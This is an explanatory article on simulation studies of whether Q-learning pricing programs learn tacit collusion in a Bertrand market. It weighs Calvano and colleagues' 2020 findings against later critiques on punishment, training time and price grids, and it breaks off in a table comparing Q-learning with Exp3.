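# Q-learning pricing agents that learn to collude

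## What did the 2020 experiment do, and what did it find?

Many firms let software set their prices. Hotels and airlines have done so for decades, and small sellers now do it on online marketplaces. In a 2015 sample of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon items, Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson found that over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing. Older programs follow rules that a person wrote, while newer ones learn by trial and error which prices earn the most. Some competition economists worried that if every seller in a market used a learning program, the programs might settle on high prices together, even with no instruction to do so and no way to communicate. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They gave each seller in a simulated market a simple learning program and let the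 programs price against each other until their behaviour stopped changing. Prices settled well above the competitive level.

In the Bertrand model, the standard model of price competition, sellers set their prices at the same time, customers choose, and each seller collects its profit. Economists use the Nash price as the competitive benchmark. At that price, neither seller can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. Both sellers would earn more at the monopoly price than at the Nash price, but in a single round each has a reason to undercut the other and take its customers.

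When the same sellers compete repeatedly, each can base its price on earlier prices, so a seller considering a price cut must account for what its rival will charge afterwards. Suppose each seller keeps its price high as long as the other does, and lowers it for a while after a cut. A cut is then unprofitable if the profit lost in later rounds exceeds the profit gained in the round of the cut. Economists call such a pair of strategies a reward-punishment scheme. Keeping prices high this way without any agreement or communication is called tacit collusion.

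Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in using "collusion" only for high prices supported by a reward-punishment scheme. Prices can also be high because a program has failed to discover that a lower price would earn more. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, describes how a program can come to price high in a wide range of situations because high prices happened to be profitable during training, without learning to respond to a rival's price cut. A competitor can exploit such a program by undercutting it, and a firm that noticed the lost profit would probably replace it. When programs punish price cuts, this correction isn't available, and high prices can last even if every seller is pricing as profitably as it can.

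An earlier simulation shows how hard it is to tell the two cases apart from outcomes alone. Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, used the same family of programs in a market where firms choose quantities, so lower total output means a higher price. In the version reprinted in Waltman's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, two firms would together produce 24 units in the Nash equilibrium and 18 if they maximised joint profit. The programs' combined output averaged between 20.8 and 22.8 units, depending on how fast they learned. They had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not punish a rival for its last move.

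Waltman and Kaymak still called the outcome collusive, because they applied the word to any joint profit above the Nash level. Calvano and colleagues thought the programs might have failed to learn, and said that memoryless, short-sighted programs cut output even more than the others. The results are more mixed. With two firms, far-sighted programs with memory restricted output further (to 19.6 units), but with four or five firms they restricted it less. Waltman calls the overall difference "not very large". Still, programs that could not punish rivals did restrict output, so a convincing demonstration of collusion had to examine strategies as well as prices.

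### The market

Two sellers offer products that are close but imperfect substitutes, and each unit costs its seller 1. Demand follows the logit formula, a common choice in empirical work on real industries:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a_1-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a_2-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here p_i is seller i's price and q_i is the share of customers who buy from it. Each product's quality, a_i, is 2. The parameter μ = 0.25 describes how different the products seem to buyers. When μ is smaller, more buyers switch if one seller is slightly cheaper. The term with a_0 = 0 represents the option of buying neither product. A seller's profit in a round is its margin times its sales, (p_i − 1)q_i.

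For these values, *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2023) gives a Nash price of 1.4729 and a monopoly price of 1.9250. According to the formula, each seller serves about 47 percent of the customers at the Nash price and earns 0.223 per round. At the monopoly price, each seller earns 0.337, although the share of customers who buy nothing rises from about 6 percent to more than a quarter. If one seller then cuts its price to 1.66 while the other keeps the monopoly price, the first earns 0.412 in that round and its rival earns 0.200.

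So the cut gains the seller about 0.07 once, while a return to Nash pricing would cost it about 0.11 in every later round. The weight of those later losses depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit next round. If the punishment lasted forever, a δ of about 0.4 would deter the cut, and the experiment uses 0.95. Sellers who understood the game could therefore easily sustain the monopoly price, but they could also stay at the Nash price, since repeated games of this kind have many equilibria. Theory does not determine which equilibrium, if any, a pair of learning programs will find.

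### The programs

Each seller is a program that runs Q-learning, a method that the computer scientist Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program can charge one of 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 (just below the Nash price) to 1.97 (just above the monopoly price). It keeps a table, called the Q-matrix, with a row for each possible pair of prices from the previous round (the state) and a column for each price it could charge next. This gives 225 rows (15 × 15) and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that column's price after that row's pair of prices. Because the row depends on the rival's last price, a program can in principle respond to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price, although it isn't programmed to.

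At the start, the cells hold the discounted profits that a seller would earn against a rival pricing at random. From then on the program learns only from the prices and profits it observes. In each round both programs look up the row for the last pair of prices. Usually a program takes the price with the highest estimate in that row. With probability

$$\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$$

it picks one of the 15 prices at random instead. This is exploration, and it fades as the number of rounds t grows, faster if β is larger. After the round the program revises the one cell it has just used:

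$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here s is the state, a is the price the agent chose, π is the profit it earned, and s′ is the new state that the two prices produced. The term in square brackets is a new estimate of the entry's value, equal to the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best cell in the row for s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate.

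In an example with invented numbers, a cell holds 5.60, the round's profit is 0.34, and the best entry in the next row is 5.80. With α = 0.15, the new estimate is 0.34 + 0.95 × 5.80 = 5.85, and the cell changes to 0.85 × 5.60 + 0.15 × 5.85, or about 5.64. For comparison, earning the Nash profit in every round forever is worth about 4.46, and earning the monopoly profit is worth about 6.75.

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning finds the best policy under certain conditions. Among them, the program must keep trying every action in every state, and the link between actions and their consequences must stay the same. A rival that is also learning violates the second condition. For example, the program's table has a cell for charging 1.78 after both sellers charged 1.78. Early in a session the rival responds with a random price, and later it may match 1.78 or drop to 1.54, but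 the profits from all these rounds go into the same cell. The entry therefore blends profits earned against several strategies, most of which the rival no longer uses. Each update can also change the program's own pricing, which makes the rival's table out of date.

There is therefore no guarantee that the two tables will stop changing or that, if they do, each strategy will be the best response to the other. Frick notes that more advanced learning methods also lack a general guarantee in this market. Collusion adds its own complication, according to the same article. Punishment is impossible against a rival that prices at random, so no program can learn a collusive strategy until exploration has become rare.

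Calvano and colleagues checked whether the programs had settled. They ended a session once both programs' preferred prices in all 225 states had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row. Nearly all sessions met this condition, typically after hundreds of thousands of rounds or more. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 settings, which combined 100 values of α between 0.025 and 0.25 with 100 values of β up to 2 × 10⁻⁵. For closer study they picked α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶. At that β, a program still explores in about 14 percent of rounds after half a million rounds and in about 2 percent after a million. It visits each cell about 20 times on average through random exploration alone, which reduces the weight of the starting value to about 3 percent.

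### Where prices settled

The main measure of the outcome is the profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N}$$

The profit gain is the difference between the sellers' average profit after convergence and the profit at Nash prices, divided by the difference between monopoly profit and Nash profit. A gain of 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel.

Across the grid of α and β, the average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent. This narrow range matters more than the exact level because it shows that the result did not depend on one lucky pair of parameters. The gain tended to be highest when the programs learned slowly and explored for a long time, up to a point. In the representative setting, the average gain was 85 percent, or a profit of about 0.320 per round, compared with 0.223 at Nash prices and 0.337 at monopoly prices.

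Profit changes very little near the monopoly price, so sellers can earn most of the extra profit at prices well below it. Prices can therefore rise less than 85 percent of the way to monopoly and still give a profit gain of 85 percent. In sessions where both sellers settled on the same price, the most common was 1.78. By the demand formula, that price gives a profit gain of about 87 percent, although it is only two thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. At that price, customers pay about a fifth more than under competition.

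Only about 28 percent of sessions ended with both sellers charging the same constant price. In another 37 percent, each seller held a constant price but the two prices differed, even though the sellers and their programs started out identical. In the remaining sessions prices cycled, repeating every two rounds in two thirds of them. Calvano and colleagues suggest that in many of these short cycles, prices move around a level that falls between two of the 15 available prices. Cycles of three or more rounds, which occurred in 12 percent of sessions, look more like incomplete coordination, and the profit gain in those sessions was lower, at 79 percent.

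These results would be weak evidence of collusion if the programs priced high under all conditions, as the memoryless firms of Waltman and Kaymak seemed to do. Calvano and colleagues therefore removed the conditions for collusion. Without any memory of past prices, the programs reached a profit gain of only 18.5 percent, according to the paper's online appendix. Even that figure overstates the departure from competition, because the Nash price is not one of the 15 available prices and the nearest one above it already produces a gain of about 12 percent. Making the programs short-sighted had a similar effect. As δ fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the gain dropped to 16 percent. Below 0.35 it rose slightly, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a lower δ also speeds up the updating of the table and so disturbs learning.

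Differences in exploration may explain why memoryless programs came close to competition here but not in 2008. In Waltman's account, the 2008 result depends on programs experimenting less when their estimates for two actions are far apart, which makes them slow to leave a profitable collusive state. When the probability of experimenting was fixed, simulated firms typically spent most of their time in the Nash state. The programs in the 2020 experiment also explored without regard to their estimates, since their probability of experimenting depended only on time.

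The contrast between programs with and without memory is circumstantial evidence that strategy keeps prices up. For direct evidence, the authors forced trained programs to cut their prices and recorded how the rival reacted.

### Changing the market

Frick records that other researchers have since replicated the basic finding. The 2020 experiment also varied the market while keeping α and β at their representative values.

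| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers (baseline) | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Unequal costs: 1 for one seller, 0.25 for the other | 71% |
| Random demand, moderate shocks | 80% |
| Random demand, largest shocks | 70% |
| A third seller enters and leaves at random | 57–58% |
| Products identical in buyers' eyes | 77% |
| Linear instead of logit demand | 63–87% |

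The decline with more sellers agrees with theory, but part of the drop in the table comes from too little training. A third seller enlarges the Q-matrix from 3,375 cells to about 50,000, and a fourth to more than 750,000, so with β unchanged each cell gets far fewer visits. When Calvano and colleagues gave three programs more exploration and a slower learning rate, the profit gain rose from 64 to 75 percent. Longer memory also enlarges the matrix. Two sellers whose programs store two rounds of prices need as many cells as four sellers with one round, and their profit gain was 57 percent. Groups of people in laboratory markets have often colluded less than the programs. Early experiments found tacit collusion frequently with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four, though some later ones found human groups of three or four that matched the programs.

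The profit gain fell only to 71 percent in the test with the most unequal costs, where the lower-cost seller would serve 72 percent of the two sellers' customers at Nash prices. Unequal costs should make coordination harder, because the sellers have to find a split of the profit as well as a price level. Calvano and colleagues argue that even this drop need not reflect trouble in coordinating. Maximizing joint profit would require the higher-cost seller to give up sales to the lower-cost one. Because the programs could not pay compensation, they settled on prices that favoured the higher-cost seller and kept joint profit below its maximum.

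In the runs with random demand, the attractiveness of buying nothing rose or fell randomly each round, and the programs set their prices before they could see the change. Collusion weakened but did not disappear. It weakened more when an outside seller randomly joined or left the market, with a probability of 0.1 or 0.01 percent per round. The profit gain then fell below 60 percent, and punishments became so mild that a price cut would have been profitable in more than half of the cases. This result casts doubt on the idea that high profits always come with effective punishment, because a profit gain of 57 percent is still far above the competitive level.

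Calvano and colleagues made all these changes one at a time, and concede that the model remains highly stylised as a result. They also left out lasting changes in one firm's costs or demand that its rival cannot observe, which real sellers face constantly. With such changes, a rival's lower price might reflect cheaper supplies or an attempt to steal customers, and a program that punishes every price cut would start price wars even when the cause was cheaper supplies.

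## Are the high prices really held up by punishment?

In their forced-deviation test, or "impulse response," Calvano and colleagues made one trained program cut its price for a single round while the other kept pricing from its own table. Both programs followed their tables from the next round on. On average, the rival cut its price too, and in most cases both prices returned to their old level after 5 to 7 rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and lowered the deviating program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent.

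When both programs were charging 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the other dropped to about 1.54 on average, whether the cut was large or small. The first program then moved close to the same level, raising its price after a cut to 1.43 and lowering it further, to about 1.55, after a cut to 1.74. Calvano and colleagues argue that a punishment would push prices below a small cut in this way, but a mechanical drift back to the resting point would not. They add that the first program had no reason to lower its price again unless its table already reflected the rival's coming response.

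Overshooting does rule out a smooth return, but a Q-matrix need not be smooth, because the program learns each row separately. If most rows away from the usual prices lead to a low price, any disturbance will make both programs cut their prices to a similar level before they recover. The 2020 figures fit this description. For starting prices anywhere between 1.62 and 1.97, the rival's next price averaged roughly 1.5 to 1.6. Across the grid of α and β, the size of the rival's cut had a correlation of 0.76 with the profit gain, which the authors took as a further sign of collusion. That evidence is weaker if the rival's price always falls to about the same level, because pairs that start higher will then show bigger cuts automatically.

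Calvano and colleagues also checked whether each program's strategy was a best response to its rival's. In about half of the sessions, both programs played best responses in the states they reached, and on average a program gave up only 0.2 percent of its profit. Both played best responses in 67 percent of sessions with constant prices, but in only 2.5 percent of sessions with cycles of three or more rounds. The profit gain was about 85 percent in sessions where both played best responses, the same as overall, so high prices did not seem to depend on mistakes. However, the strategies were very rarely best responses from all 225 states. The 2020 case for punishment consists of these results and the fall in profits when programs had no memory or gave little weight to the future.

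### A pair that passes the test without colluding

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, showed that the cut-and-return pattern can come from strategies that do not sustain collusion. They reduced the market to two prices, the Nash price (low) and the monopoly price (high), which gives these profits per round:

| | Second seller charges high | Second seller charges low |
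|---|---|---|
| **First seller charges high** | Both earn R = 0.3375 | First earns S = 0.1180, second earns T = 0.3679 |
| **First seller charges low** | First earns T = 0.3679, second earns S = 0.1180 | Both earn P = 0.2229 |

A strategy is now a list of four prices, written with C for high and D for low. The letters give the seller's next price after four possible rounds, in this order: both charged high, only the rival charged low, only the seller itself charged low, and both charged low. In the counterexample the first seller plays CCDC and the second plays CDCC. Both charge the high price until someone forces the first seller to cut:

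| Round | First seller | Second seller | First seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | high | high | 0.3375 |
| 1 | low (forced) | high | 0.3679 |
| 2 | low | low | 0.2229 |
| 3 | high | high | 0.3375 |

The second seller answers the cut, both prices return, and the first seller loses money overall. It earns T and then P where it would have earned R twice, so the cut is unprofitable whenever

$$T+\delta P < R+\delta R, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta > \frac{T-R}{R-P} = 0.2653.$$

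At δ = 0.95 the pair passes easily. But the first seller never punishes an undercut by the second, because CCDC sets the high price after a round in which only the rival charged the low one. The second seller could charge the low price forever and earn 0.3679 per round, leaving the first with 0.1180. So these strategies are not an equilibrium, even though the forced cut produced exactly the expected pattern.

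Forcing the second seller to cut its price would have exposed this pair. In the 2020 sessions the two programs started out identical, so in such a pair a forced cut should fall on the seller that goes unpunished about half the time. Fewer than 5 percent of forced cuts were profitable, so pairs with this exact defect can have made up at most about a tenth of the sessions. A one-round test can still miss pairs that only a longer deviation would exploit. Den Boer and colleagues wanted researchers to study permanent price changes as well, and to count the sessions that meet a formal definition of punishment instead of reporting averages.

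With two prices, each seller has only 16 strategies, so every pair can be checked. The check found three equilibria. In one, both sellers always charge the low price. In another, called grim trigger, both charge the high price until either deviates, then charge the low price forever. The third is win-stay-lose-shift, in which a seller charges the high price if both sellers made the same choice in the last round and the low price otherwise. If one seller cuts its price once, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high price.

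Of 1,000 simulated runs at δ = 0.95, 41 percent ended in win-stay-lose-shift and 2.4 percent in grim trigger, so about 43 percent ended in a collusive equilibrium. Another 3.6 percent ended with both sellers always charging the low price, and about 53 percent ended in no equilibrium. Yet by the end both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so many of the high prices came from runs without a collusive equilibrium. When exploration faded ten or a hundred times more slowly, the share of runs ending in a collusive equilibrium rose to about 55 percent.

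These numbers contradict the claim that such programs systematically learn to collude, but collusive equilibria are still common. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports a similar result in another simplified market, where Q-learning programs learned to punish deviations and the most successful ones played win-stay-lose-shift. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* accepts that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria and objects mainly to how long this takes.

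### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Checking every pair of strategies is impossible with 15 prices, since the number of pairs has 530 digits. But a computer can find the exact best response to one program's fixed strategy, because that problem has only 225 states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, did this for 1,024 pairs of programs. They trained each pair in the 2020 market for two million rounds, then switched learning off before testing. The pairs' prices averaged about 1.78.

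The original pattern recurred. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs both programs returned to their earlier prices or price cycle. This answers den Boer and colleagues' worry that the 2020 averages might hide many sessions with no such response. The one-round cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. On average, it gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 in later rounds.

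Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price, on average to about 1.51, much as it did after a price cut. Epivent and Lambin (2024) had found this response earlier, in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*. They also found programs that settled on outcomes worse than Nash and punished departures from them. Such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium, but it doesn't look like collusion among people, who have little reason to start a price war when a competitor charges more. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic collusion* that the collusion is still genuine, because grim trigger also punishes price increases, but they called it puzzling that programs learn this by trial and error.

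The audit and the 2020 paper disagree most directly about why prices return. When two programs no longer learn or explore, each pair of prices leads to only one next pair, so play must eventually repeat. In 89 percent of the audited pairs of programs, all 225 starting points led to the same final prices or cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the return is no sign of punishment, since these programs would go back to their usual prices after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had reported nearly the same result, with prices returning from every starting point in 92 percent of sessions. They took it to mean that the programs had learned to restart cooperation even after both had deviated.

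The two-price game suggests that a return to earlier prices does not show whether punishment holds them up. Two sellers playing win-stay-lose-shift return to the high price from all four states, as do the CCDC and CDCC sellers, but only the win-stay-lose-shift sellers are in a collusive equilibrium. Training clearly makes a return more likely and faster. Trained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 99 percent of trials, while pairs of randomly filled tables did so in only 70 percent and took almost three times as long.

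In another test, the trained programs played against a scripted grim-trigger rival, which keeps its price at a cooperative level until it is undercut and then punishes permanently. Play began at the cooperative price, and 77 percent of the programs undercut the rival within four rounds. This is good evidence that the programs had not learned a general rule for dealing with rivals that retaliate. It is weaker evidence about how they behave with their own partners, because a collusive equilibrium only requires each strategy to be a best response to the partner's strategy, and these programs could no longer learn from the new rival's reaction.

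The best-response calculation is stronger evidence against the 2020 interpretation. Against its own partner's fixed strategy, the average program could have raised its discounted profit by 17.5 percent. The one-round cut can still fail because the program then returns to its old table, which often keeps its price low. The best deviation can change the price in every later round as well. For a program earning 0.32 per round, 17.5 percent more would be about 0.376, above the 0.337 that each seller earns at the monopoly price. It could earn that much only by repeatedly taking customers from its partner, so the partner's response must be too weak to prevent this.

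These figures appear to conflict with the 2020 results. Both programs played exact best responses in only one of the 1,024 audited pairs, compared with about half of the sessions in 2020. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two papers measured different things. As they read it, the 2020 calculation tested whether a program could gain by changing one price and then returning to its own strategy, and only in states the pair actually reached. A pair can pass that test even if one of its programs could gain from a longer deviation that leads into other states.

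The 2020 text does not clearly support this reading. It describes computing each program's optimal strategy against its rival's final strategy, which would include longer deviations. But it also says the calculation reduces to a system of linear equations, which fits the audit's reading better, because finding a full optimum requires choosing the best price in every state. Differences in training could also explain part of the gap, since the audit used a fixed number of rounds and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 rounds. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4 percent, but they retrained only five pairs, too few to estimate how often an equilibrium occurs. The 2020 code is public, so running the full calculation on a thousand original sessions should resolve the conflict.

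### High prices without punishment

If punishment is incomplete, something else must stop the programs from finding the profitable deviation. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, point to the way programs update their estimates. Suppose a seller charges $7 while its rival charges $8. Standard Q-learning revises only the estimate for $7. A program that knows how demand works could also calculate what $6 would have earned against the rival's $8 and revise the estimate for $6. Asker and colleagues call the first method asynchronous and the second synchronous.

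The comparison of synchronous and asynchronous programs used a market with identical products, a unit cost of 2 and a monopoly price of 10. The programs gave no weight to future profits, so punishment could not deter them. Synchronous programs quickly reached prices just above cost, while asynchronous programs settled far higher. An asynchronous program may have tried a lower price when its rival was also charging little, and recorded a poor profit. If it never tries that price again, the old estimate stays in the table after the rival's price has risen. Random experimentation reduced prices only somewhat. Prices fell much more when the program was given the information that demand falls as price rises, because it could then correct its estimates for prices it had not charged.

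When Asker and colleagues gave programs memory and a concern for future profits, even synchronous programs priced above the competitive level, though well below asynchronous ones. Some of that increase came from the threat of lower future profits after a deviation. Asker and colleagues compared these results with those of programs that could not respond to past prices, and concluded that a significant part of the price increase is unrelated to punishment.

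Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe how errors in two programs' estimates can become linked. They studied programs without memory, for which charging the low price is always the better choice. In the two-price market, if both programs charge low, each earns only P, and their estimates for the low price fall together. Once these drop below the estimates for the high price, both programs switch to high at about the same time and earn R. The high price then looks good to each program, but only because the other switched too. The programs can keep alternating like this without any threat. According to the 2023 reply by Calvano and colleagues, the effect depends on limited random exploration, and programs that explore more learn to charge low.

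Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved when a high price becomes permanent. In their model, firms remember the last round's prices and stop experimenting at some time T. Two conditions on the tables at that moment are enough. First, every firm's estimate for the high price must be larger than its estimates for all other prices, both after the last prices charged during experimentation and after a round in which everyone charged high. Second, for every other price p,

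$$\pi(p^C) \ge (1-\delta)\,Q_T(p^C,p).$$

π(p^C) is a firm's profit when all firms charge the high price p^C, and Q_T(p^C, p) is its estimate of the value of charging p after such a round. With R = 0.3375 and δ = 0.95, no such estimate may exceed 6.75, the value of earning R forever. All firms then charge the high price in every later round. Both conditions are about what the firms have learned, so the theorem holds even if undercutting would in fact be profitable.

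Chica and colleagues also proved that firms can reach this point from tables filled with zeros. Their proof follows one possible history in which every firm charges the high price throughout the experimentation phase and never learns what undercutting would earn. With two firms and 15 prices, their lower bound on the probability of this happening is at most about 1 in 50,000, so the proof shows that the outcome is possible but not how common it is. By the same reasoning, firms can also get stuck at the competitive price. Other tables that satisfy the theorem's conditions do contain punishments, so the theorem is compatible with both sides of the dispute. One of these punishments is grim trigger, which is an equilibrium if firms are patient enough.

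### Does better exploration remove the mistakes?

In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues accept that some high prices come from programs failing to find a better option. They call this spurious collusion and trace it mainly to one way of exploring. In Asker and colleagues' main example, every estimate starts far too high. A program tries a price, earns less than estimated, and moves on to another until its estimates match the profits it has earned. The 2020 programs explored at random instead.

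The reply compares the two methods in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Without memory, programs that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while programs with inflated starting estimates settled much higher. When the programs had memory but were very short-sighted, random exploration again led to competitive prices and inflated estimates to high ones. As δ rose, the randomly exploring programs charged more, until they earned over 80 percent of monopoly profits. In forced-deviation tests, these programs punished price cuts, but the memoryless or short-sighted programs with inflated estimates did not.

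This is a good answer to the claim that Q-learning always drifts towards high prices, but a weaker answer to the audit, whose programs also explored at random and still left large gains untaken. The comparison between programs with and without memory has a further problem, because removing memory does more than make punishment impossible. It also shrinks the table from 3,375 cells to 15, so at the same β each cell gets 225 times as much random exploration. Memoryless programs might price competitively only because they have tried undercutting often enough. The reply gives β as 4 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the representative value in the 2020 paper. If that figure also applies to the programs with memory, random exploration visited each of their cells only about 0.2 times on average, whereas the 2020 paper treated four visits as barely sufficient.

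The discount-factor results are harder to explain without punishment, because changing δ does not change the size of the table. If programs charged high prices only because they had stopped trying lower ones, short-sighted programs with a table of the same size should often charge high prices too. In the 2020 experiments they priced close to the competitive level, although the effect of δ on the speed of updating may have contributed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran their audit only at δ = 0.95, so it is unknown whether the gain from the best deviation shrinks as programs become more patient, as it should if punishment sustains the high prices.

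## Could this happen in a real market?

Calvano and colleagues report that their simulated sellers needed between about 400,000 and several million rounds to reach stable prices, depending on how long they explored. The average at the midpoint of the grid of α and β was 850,000 rounds, which would take about 1.6 years at one price a minute or 97 years at one price an hour. Faster computers wouldn't help, because a whole session already takes only a few seconds of computing time. Frick points out that each round in a real market has to last long enough for customers to react to the new prices and for the seller to see its profit.

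Q-learning is slow partly because it updates one cell at a time. Den Boer and colleagues use their two-price market to explain two further causes. The first is that no collusive equilibrium exists while the programs explore heavily, since a rival that prices at random cannot punish. In the simulation, with β = 10⁻⁴, grim trigger became an equilibrium only when the probability of exploring fell below 0.515, in round 6,633. Win-stay-lose-shift became an equilibrium only when it fell below 0.292, in round 12,308, and almost no pair played that strategy earlier. At the representative β of the 2020 experiment, the probability takes about 308,000 rounds to fall to 0.292, although the threshold may differ with 15 prices.

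The second cause is that both programs then have to discover the high price together. Most still have a higher estimate for the low price at this point, so both charge the high price only if both explore and happen to pick it. The probability of this is ε²/4, which is about 2 percent in round 12,308 and less than 0.01 percent by round 40,000. Each program must also learn to repeat the high price afterwards. If only one repeats it, that program earns only 0.118 and lowers its estimate again. Both programs therefore have to switch to the high price at nearly the same time, before exploration dies out. When exploration faded ten times faster, the share of runs ending in a collusive equilibrium fell from over 40 percent to 16 percent, and at a hundred times faster it was about 1 percent.

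Den Boer and colleagues also calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, all profits after round 165 contribute less than 0.1 percent of the total value, whatever prices the sellers charge. During those 165 rounds the programs price almost entirely at random. Even with the fastest-fading exploration in the 2020 grid, a program would follow its table less than once on average. A firm that discounted profits at this rate would gain practically nothing from collusion that began hundreds of thousands of rounds later.

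This argument assumes that the discount factor, δ = 0.95, describes the firm's own patience as well as the program's setting. No firm that changes prices hourly values profits 5 percent less for each hour of delay. Frick notes that even a factor of 0.99 per half hour would imply a yearly factor of about 10⁻⁷⁷. By den Boer and colleagues' formula, a discount factor of about 0.99998 would extend the horizon to 400,000 rounds. They reply that Q-learning works badly when δ is very close to 1, and in the two-price market the share of collusive equilibria then falls to zero. But a patient firm could still set δ to 0.95 in its program. The 97 years are a stronger objection, because even a very patient firm would not wait that long.

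Calvano and colleagues' main answer is that firms can train their programs in a simulation first. They also answer that prices start to rise long before the programs settle. They calculated what the programs would earn if they charged the Nash price whenever they were not exploring. Actual profits exceeded this benchmark early in the sessions, though only modestly at first. They also mention that financial markets can have millions of interactions within days or even hours, but accept that their model would need different assumptions about supply and demand there.

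### Training before entering the market

Calvano and colleagues think firms would train pricing programs before using them, much as the Go-playing program AlphaGo trained against itself for weeks before it faced professional players. They say the main difficulty is that collusion depends on coordinating with a particular rival, and different pairs may coordinate in different ways, whereas most of what a program learns about Go is useful against any opponent. Den Boer and colleagues add that a firm can learn what its customers will pay only by selling to them.

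Calvano and colleagues tested how much of the training carries over to a new partner by pairing programs from different sessions. They switched off exploration but let the programs keep updating their tables. The average profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. It returned to the original level if exploration was switched back on. The programs lost almost all their coordination when they changed partners, but their earlier training let them relearn it much faster.

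Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also rematched their trained programs with learning switched off. Across 2,000 random pairings, the collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, equivalent to a drop in the average price from about 1.78 to 1.53. By the demand formula, two sellers charging 1.53 would have a profit gain of about 20 percent, so the initial loss was similar in the two experiments. The index was still only 0.14 when the rematched programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Since these programs already charged the same price, they had evidently failed to learn compatible responses to other prices.

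Whether the recovery makes collusion practical depends on how often sellers change their prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso estimate that recovery takes tens of thousands of rounds, during which poor coordination lowers the firms' profits. At one price an hour this would take more than a year, but at one price a minute it could take only weeks. Real programs would probably need longer, because each firm would have to train its program in its own imperfect model of the market, whereas the rematched programs had all trained in exactly the market where they later met.

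Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn had run a similar test in 2022, with 20 possible prices and learning switched off. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, programs from sessions that differed only in their random numbers returned on average to Nash pricing when paired with each other. Eschenbaum and his co-authors attribute this to overfitting, meaning that each program had adapted too closely to its training partner. When they let each program observe only its own last price, prices stayed high after the change of partner. But such a program cannot detect a rival's price cut, so it cannot directly punish one, and punishment was supposed to protect high prices from undercutting.

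### How much depends on the available prices?

In the 2020 market, 13 of the 15 available prices are above the Nash price. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two sellers choosing among them at random would charge 1.70 on average and earn 0.280 per round, a profit gain of about 50 percent. If the 15 prices were instead centred on the Nash price and started just above cost, random pricing would earn 0.172, less than the Nash profit of 0.223. The high profits early in a session therefore come from the choice of prices. The experimenters chose those prices and filled the starting tables using information about demand that a real firm would not have.

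The price range does not explain the prices that trained programs settled on. They most often settled at 1.78, above the random average, while programs without memory, choosing from the same 15 prices, came close to Nash pricing. When Calvano and colleagues extended the range down to just below cost, the profit gain fell but stayed above 60 percent.

Real sellers can choose among many more than 15 prices, and more choices could make coordination harder. With 100 prices in the same range, Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 70 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a collusion index that fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.24 with 100. Part of the gap between the studies comes from their different measures, but if both sellers charge the same price, an index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit gain of about 37 percent, still far below 70 percent.

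Training probably explains much of the rest, because only the audit stopped after a fixed two million rounds. With 100 prices, the Q-matrix has a million cells, so each gets only two updates on average. The index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is also the best price against a rival that prices at random, according to den Boer and colleagues. Nearly all pairs in the audit ended at this level, with a standard deviation below 0.003. The programs may have learned only how to price against a random rival before they stopped exploring. If so, the result shows how much training a larger table needs, but not whether well-trained programs would collude less with more prices.

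### Would firms choose these programs?

A firm also has to prefer such a program to the alternatives. Den Boer and colleagues tested Q-learning against Exp3, a standard method that gradually favours prices that have earned more and ignores the rival's past prices. The table gives the first seller's profit from the start of learning, with a discount factor of 0.9999, on the same scale as the profit gain.

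| First seller uses | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

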